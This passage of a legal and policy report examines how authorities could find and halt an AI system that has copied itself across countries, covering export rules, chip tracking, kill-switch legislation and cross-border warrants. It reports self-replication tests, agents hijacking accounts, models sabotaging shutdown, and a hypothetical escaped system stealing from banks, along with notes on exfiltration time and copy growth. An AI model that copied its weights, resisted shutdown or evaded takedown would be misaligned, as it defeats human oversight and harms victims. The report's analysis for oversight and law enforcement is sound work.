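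Investigators can also start with the companies that rent out AI chips. A cloud company knows which account is using which machines, who pays for them, and how much traffic goes in and out. It generally does not know which model a customer is running, because it has no reason to inspect the customer's files and may have promised not to. An order for the records of one named account is therefore much more useful than a request to search every customer for a particular model.

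### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

Provider records help little if the customer gave a false name. Governments can require cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks already do. In January 2026, the US government made such checks a condition of some chip exports to China. The company receiving the chips must screen remote users to keep out unauthorised ones (Federal Register, 2026).

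A much broader American rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries when they could not buy them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that remotely provide "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must investigate their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those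 online shops use.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of a chip's computing power. The threshold can apply to a single data centre or to several that share work. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

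The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later starts serving a restricted company. Exporters should keep records of how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre will not provide this information, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

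The rule therefore puts pressure on foreign data centres without sending American officials abroad, because a data centre that ignores it risks losing access to American chips. But its legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had previously advised that export rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The Bureau had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had them.

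The rule gives limited help in finding a particular AI system. It creates no general register of users, and the checks cover who owns the customer, not which programs the customer runs. A model that fits on one eight-chip server would use only about 1% of the threshold. A German company with no ties to a restricted country could rent thousands of chips in Norway without needing a licence under this part of the rule.

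Investigators may benefit more from the records that American exporters will now have about customer checks at data centres abroad. A US court can order the exporters to hand over these records. Even if the records do not identify the customer, they could help investigators work out which data centre to approach.

### Chip registers and location checks

Another approach is to track the chips. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, argue that authorities must know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI development. They assessed how ready each method was for use.

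They found no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors, or to inspecting data centres. A register of these shipments would list where each large batch of chips had gone, and inspectors could visit to check that the chips were still there. Some governments are moving in this direction. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

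Barnett and colleagues rated location checks built into the chips much lower, judging that they lacked even working prototypes in 2025. One proposed method measures how long signals take to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer.

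A location check can show that a chip is not in China, but it may not identify the host state. A circle of 1,000 kilometres around Singapore also includes much of Malaysia and parts of Indonesia. Using several servers in different places would narrow the area, though not always to one side of a border. The check also does not show what the chip is running, so investigators would still need the data centre's records to connect it with a particular AI system.

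### Whether models can copy themselves

All these methods become harder to use if an AI system can copy its weights to new machines. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had created separate working copies of themselves, one in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. These models already had access to their own weights, which a commercial model normally does not have.

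In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute used RepliBench, a set of tasks, to test the skills a model would need to spread on its own. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. Models could rent servers from cloud companies and copy weights out of systems with simple protections, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running for long. Their difficulty with identity checks suggests that customer checks are an obstacle, but this evidence is old and comes from models far weaker than today's.

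The Hugging Face incident gives more recent evidence on some of these skills. The agents took over other people's accounts, so they did not need to pass an identity check. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. An agent with that access could start programs on somebody else's hardware, although the agents in July did not move their own weights there.

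A large model also takes longer to move than stolen files. One file the agents took, a private test archive, was 731 megabytes. A terabyte of weights is more than a thousand times larger and would take over two hours to send at one gigabit per second. A company that monitors its outgoing traffic has a good chance of noticing such a transfer, if someone responds to the alert.

### A few data centres or many home computers

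How hard it is to find an AI system depends heavily on the size of its model. Suppose first that a copy of a very capable model is running on 40 servers, rented under false names, in data centres in Germany, Malaysia, Brazil and the United States. Relatively few companies rent out such servers, and each knows where its machines are. If investigators can identify the accounts, for example from payment records or from the traffic between the servers, they can find every machine and will then know which states to ask.

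Suppose a smaller model is running on 50,000 home computers, some belonging to willing users and others infected with malware. No cloud company is involved, and no chip register includes ordinary gaming cards. If the machines regularly contact a central server, investigators can record their internet addresses and sort them by country, as Sekoia did with PlugX. If the machines communicate only with one another, as in Sality, investigators first have to infiltrate the network. Neither search would find a computer that runs its own copy and contacts none of the others.

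Barnett and colleagues make a similar distinction, rating controls at data centres as technically ready but giving their lowest rating to monitoring or restricting consumer computers. They hoped that governments could exempt these computers, unless advanced models had already spread widely or dangerous uses needed very little computing power. They also warned that control might become impossible once models had spread.

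A large model could in principle be split across many home computers, but they would have to exchange data for every word or part of a word the model produced, which would be slow over home internet connections. For now, that delay keeps the most capable models mostly in data centres. The limit will weaken as developers make smaller models more capable and as home computers get more memory.

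## Which legal powers could halt an AI system spread over several countries

Finding an AI system does not give anyone the legal power to halt it. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) argues that the term "kill switch" is misleading because a running system can be halted in at least six places, usually controlled by different companies.

| Where to halt | What stops | What may carry on | Who usually controls it |
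|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Commands it has already issued | The company running the model |
| Connections to tools and services | The agent's use of one tool | The harness, which may try another tool or route | The organisation using the agent |
| The harness's server | The harness | A new harness on another server | That organisation or its cloud company |
| The model's servers | All answers from the model | The harness, with its earlier commands | The company running the model |
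| The AI chips | Access to the hardware | Chips that buyers already have, if the only power is an export control | The chip maker or a regulator |
| The power supply | Every machine at that site | Machines at other sites | The electricity company or data centre |

None of these steps reverses payments or recalls messages the agent has already sent. Cutting the power may also corrupt the logs investigators need.

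### What AI laws require

Perez surveyed forty statutes, treaties, technical standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and only three of those apply while it is running. Under the EU's AI Act, companies must build a stop button or something similar into high-risk systems, but no public authority can order anyone to press it. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Vietnamese agencies can require a suspension after a serious incident.

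The survey found no instrument in force that covers the servers, chips or power supply an AI system runs on. But it was limited to rules written for AI, so it did not count general powers such as search warrants and injunctions.

Perez also studied how often people stop harmful AI systems. He had two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, separately classify 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. In 972 of the 1,213 incidents where AI was more than incidental, nobody stopped the system.

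Perez coded 632 of those 972 cases as ones where a stop was possible in principle but something necessary was missing. The missing element was legal authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. But for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, it was usually technology (30 of 35 cases).

The figure of 506 depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, although he accepts that no technology can reliably screen such content in advance. The two models' answers on whether a stop was feasible matched in only about 60% of incidents, and the database contains only reported incidents.

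The figure for agentic systems is a poor guide to AI systems spread over many servers, because only six of the 30 cases involved software agents. Fifteen involved vehicles and eight involved robots. In one of Perez's examples, a Tesla's cameras failed to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. The car could not detect the hazard in time, which is a different problem from having no way to switch off a program on a rented server.

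By his figures, companies, government agencies, courts and infrastructure providers stopped 209 of the other 241 systems, and automatic cut-offs stopped the remaining 32. Halting a system therefore usually means getting an organisation to act, and the obvious one to approach is the developer.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government concerning Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive required it to suspend access to the models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees.

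CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the US directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to act, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block a method of bypassing the model's safeguards.

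This is the clearest example so far of one government halting the use of an AI model worldwide. The government did not have to locate any servers or ask another state for permission, because Anthropic could cut off its customers wherever they were.

The directive is a weaker legal precedent. According to Perez, the government has not published it or stated its legal basis. Anthropic complied the same day, which shows how fast a company can act but not whether a court would have upheld the order. Anthropic objected that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute.

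Export controls are also poorly suited to halting an AI system, because they restrict who may receive a technology. If Anthropic had been able to identify foreign nationals, it could have obeyed the directive and left the models running for Americans.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives (H.R. 9917), would create a more direct power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It would apply to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, but only if the company operates the system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

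These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop the model from producing output, cut off users and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Other kinds require no damage and include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

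Any order would have to be proportionate, so the Secretary might begin by restricting some users. The company would have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and operating records, and confirm that it had obeyed. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and ask a federal appeals court for review within 60 days, but asking the Secretary would not suspend the order. Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. The bill would not give the government direct access to developers' servers, as Anadolu Agency noted.

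The bill has not become law and was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It had at least eleven cosponsors by early October, two of them Republicans, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to chair their caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Otherwise, he will have to reintroduce it next year, when Democrats will control Congress. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that President Trump has resisted measures that might hold back the industry.

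Supporters of the bill quoted in a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argue that no current law guarantees developers can shut down their most powerful systems. One supporter also expects companies with reliable controls to win customers in higher-stakes markets. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the concern that orders could interrupt businesses that depend on the models. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules.

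Perez objects that the Secretary could act only after an incident, and that the bill sets no time limit on orders and no conditions for restarting a system. The first objection is weaker, because some of the incidents the bill covers are warning signs that may come before any harm. The second is stronger, because a company could be left under an order indefinitely without knowing what it had to fix.

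The bill would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face incident that prompted it. It excludes events during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the intrusion began in a test using an unreleased OpenAI model.

### Copies the developer does not control

If a model gained access to its own weights and copied them to servers outside its developer's network, that would be a covered incident, but the Secretary could give orders only to a company that meets the bill's thresholds. The developer could stop the model on its own machines, but a fine would not enable it to stop the copies elsewhere.

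The same is true of a model whose developer has published the weights. The developer can remove the download page, but people who already have the file can keep using it. A cloud company that sells access to such a model might be covered if it earned enough from it. A company that merely rents out servers probably would not be, because it does not operate the model. (This is an inference from the bill's definitions.)

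Other powers over developers also give officials no control of a stolen copy. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The European Commission can already require the provider of a general-purpose model to withdraw or recall it.

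### One system on three kinds of machine

Suppose an AI system has copied itself out of an American developer's network and is stealing from bank accounts in California. It runs as 40 copies, each on a server with eight AI chips. The developer has shut down the original, so investigators have to deal with the servers running the copies.

The table shows what they could probably do in three versions of this case. Most of it is inferred from general rules, because no AI law in Perez's survey covers the servers.

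| | US provider's machines in Ireland and Singapore | Servers rented from a South Korean host | Hijacked machines behind relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | US injunction against fraud, with an order to the provider | Seizure or shutdown under Korean law | US warrant for remote access; local orders abroad |
| Against whom | The provider | The host | The machines, or their owners once identified |
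| Speed | Hours or days | Days if Korean police act on their own; months by formal request | Weeks or months to prepare |
| Result | All 40 copies stop | All 40 copies stop, and police may get the disks | Some copies stop |
| Territory affected | Ireland and Singapore | South Korea, with its agreement | Possibly many states, some unknown |

### A US provider's machines abroad

The provider might suspend the account without an order if the FBI asked, since cloud contracts usually let providers suspend accounts used for crime. If the provider refused, the FBI could not use the CLOUD Act to compel it, because the Act covers preserving and disclosing data, not stopping programs.

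The government's best option would probably be section 1345, the fraud law it used against the Coreflood botnet. That law should cover theft from bank accounts. The provider is not committing the fraud, so the court might also need the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue orders to make their other decisions effective. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court held that the Act allowed a court to order a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers dialled from two phones. Ending a customer's programs should be no harder for a cloud company than giving that help was for the telephone company, but the case did not involve equipment abroad.

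A court could issue an emergency order within a day or so, and the provider could then stop all 40 copies in minutes. The provider would also have to lock the account and the stored weights, or the system could start again on the same servers. If the harness runs at another company, it will keep running and may search for another model.

If no human is directing the system, it would also be unclear whether there is a crime for the court to prevent. Fraud requires intent, which criminal law generally attributes to people or companies, not software. Investigators would usually have grounds to suspect that a person was involved, so the problem would arise only if they found that nobody was. The AI Kill Switch Act would avoid it because the Act's triggers depend on what the system does.

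The American government could defend the order as it defended production orders, by arguing that it was compelling a company at home. Ireland would have somewhat stronger grounds to complain than it did about production orders, because fetching an email leaves the server in Dublin working as before, whereas this order would shut down programs running there. But Ireland would have little reason to protect a thief's programs.

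Courts have disagreed about similar orders with effects abroad. Perez contrasts *Equustek* (2017), in which Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove search results worldwide, with *Google v. CNIL* (2019), in which the EU Court of Justice declined to require worldwide removal. The provider knows where its machines are, so American officials could at least warn Ireland and Singapore first.

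California's legislature passed a more direct rule in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill, S.B. 1047, would have required companies that run large computing clusters to be able to shut down customers' models in some circumstances.

### A foreign host

If the servers belonged to a South Korean company with no office or property in the United States, an American injunction would be hard to enforce, so investigators would need help from South Korea.

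Korea's emergency shutdown power might not apply, because theft from bank accounts does not threaten anyone's life or body, and an agency may not have the power to give orders to a company that only rents out servers. If the system were disabling hospital equipment instead, only the uncertainty about the server company would remain.

Korean police would probably use ordinary criminal law to seize the servers or tell the host to disconnect them. A formal American request could take months, but Korean police could open their own investigation after a call from the FBI, much as foreign police acted against Emotet's control server in their own country. This would be the most complete halt of the three, because the police could stop the programs, keep the disks and prevent the customer from logging in again, all without infringing another state's sovereignty.

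Washington could also pressure the host by threatening its supply of American chips. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote use of some chips. Refusing a licence might make continued use illegal, but someone in Korea would still have to turn off the servers.

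### Does Rule 41 fit a system that hides nothing?

If Korea did not respond, American agents might consider entering the servers themselves. The 2016 amendment to Rule 41 would be a poor basis for this.

Paragraph (A) requires a concealed location, but these servers have ordinary internet addresses that lead to the host. If the system opened its account under a false name, it would conceal the customer but not the location.

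Paragraph (B) requires damaged computers, but these servers are working normally, and the host agreed to rent them out. A prosecutor could argue that the host would never have agreed if it had known the truth, but deceiving the host is not the same as damaging its computers. The system may have damaged the computers of the banks it stole from, but searching those would not stop the thefts at their source.

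The rule therefore seems to give agents easier access to a hacked computer than to a server that an AI system has paid for. This gap would cause little trouble inside the United States, where agents who know a server's location can apply to a judge in that district, and a court can give orders to the host. Servers in Korea are not in any American district, so there is no district to conceal, and the amendment does not purport to authorise searches abroad. If the system began using a virtual private network, paragraph (A) might fit better, but the servers would still be in Korea.

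### Hijacked machines behind relays

In the third version, the system has broken into 40 servers owned by universities and companies, and its copies communicate through Tor. Rule 41 fits this case much better because Tor conceals the machines' locations and the break-ins may count as damage in at least five districts. Judges have also approved similar warrants to delete malware.

Getting into the machines would be harder than in the botnet operations, where police used access that the hackers had set up. A capable AI system could require a cryptographic signature on every command. Agents would then have to find another flaw, or identify the machines one at a time and contact their owners.

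Contacting the servers' owners may work better than hacking. A university has good reason to disconnect an expensive server that a thief is using, and its staff can do so without a warrant. Investigators would mainly need to find the addresses behind the relays.

The system might also resist shutdown. Perez cites experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. He cautions that such tests are artificial, and in a benchmark of more realistic situations the rate was about 16%. He adds that a model can act only through its harness, which is ordinary software that people can stop regardless of what the model writes. Officers can do this on a machine they control, but copies on other machines may notice that one has gone silent and move, so officers would need to act on all of them at nearly the same time.

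The botnet removals took much longer than that, weeks or months. Forty servers are far fewer machines than those botnets had, but each one might need a different method.

Agents might also find out which country a machine was in only after they had accessed the machine. On the orthodox view, they would already have breached that country's sovereignty, and if they told its government afterwards, the government would be too late to object to the halt.

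### Copying evidence and ending a process

Prosecutors may need only one good copy of the system's files, and making that copy doesn't stop the system. Halting the system means stopping every running copy, which can destroy evidence. A server's working memory may hold passwords, encryption keys and the agent's latest instructions, which disappear when someone switches the server off.

Officers could copy everything first, but copying the weights alone could take hours. The thefts would continue in the meantime, and the system might detect the copying. Officers would often do better to save the memory and logs, stop the program, and then copy the weights. If the provider controls the machines, it can freeze the server and keep its disks.

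The two acts also differ in American law. Judge Rueter held that copying files was not a seizure because the users kept them, whereas the FBI treats deleting malware as one. Ending a process falls in between, because the customer keeps the files but loses the use of a server he has paid for. A court could reasonably call that a seizure, but no ruling discussed here decides the question.

The wording of Rule 41(b)(6) is also a problem, because it allows officers to seize or copy stored information, and a running process is an activity, not stored information. The government could cite the PlugX warrants, under which the delete command stopped the malware before removing it. But nobody had a right to run PlugX on the victims' computers, whereas an AI model may be a lawful product that one customer is misusing.

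A suspect can ask a court to exclude evidence that police copied unlawfully, but this remedy doesn't help a business if officers mistakenly stop its harmless system, because there may never be a trial. Perez proposes that emergency orders to hosts give reasons, limit disruption to other users and expire after a short period unless the government shows again that they are necessary. These safeguards matter more when officers stop a system than when they copy data, because every hour offline may cost the business money.

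### If one copy is missed

An investigator who copies files from 39 of 40 servers probably has all the evidence she needs, but if she halts an AI system on only 39 of them, the remaining copy can continue stealing and may be able to replace the others.

Even very reliable methods leave a considerable risk of missing a copy. If officers have a 99% chance of halting each copy, and the chances are independent, the probability of halting all 40 is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so they would miss at least one in about a third of such operations. If there were copies on 50,000 home computers and officers had a 99.9% chance of halting each one, about 50 would still be running on average. In practice, failures are likely to cluster, since one uncooperative host may hold several copies.

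A surviving copy could in theory multiply quickly. If each copy can send a terabyte of weights to one new server in 2.2 hours, over a connection of one gigabit per second, one copy becomes 64 after six rounds, or about 13 hours. Growth could not be faster with this connection speed and method of copying, and it would be slowed by the need for money, suitable servers and a way past any identity checks. But even if copying took a hundred times as long, the system would recover to 64 copies in under two months, well before most formal requests for legal assistance produce a result.

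Investigators would therefore want to act in every country at once, but no law can compel all the necessary companies and governments to take part. Perez compares the problem to Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. Security companies and internet registries worked together voluntarily to contain it, and one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

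Officers can make a missed copy less dangerous by also cutting off what it depends on. Banks can freeze the accounts that pay for its servers, and the companies whose services it uses can cancel its passwords and keys. The copy would then need new money and new access before it could do much. If the model's weights were already public, these measures would matter more than trying to find every file, because anyone could download the same model again.
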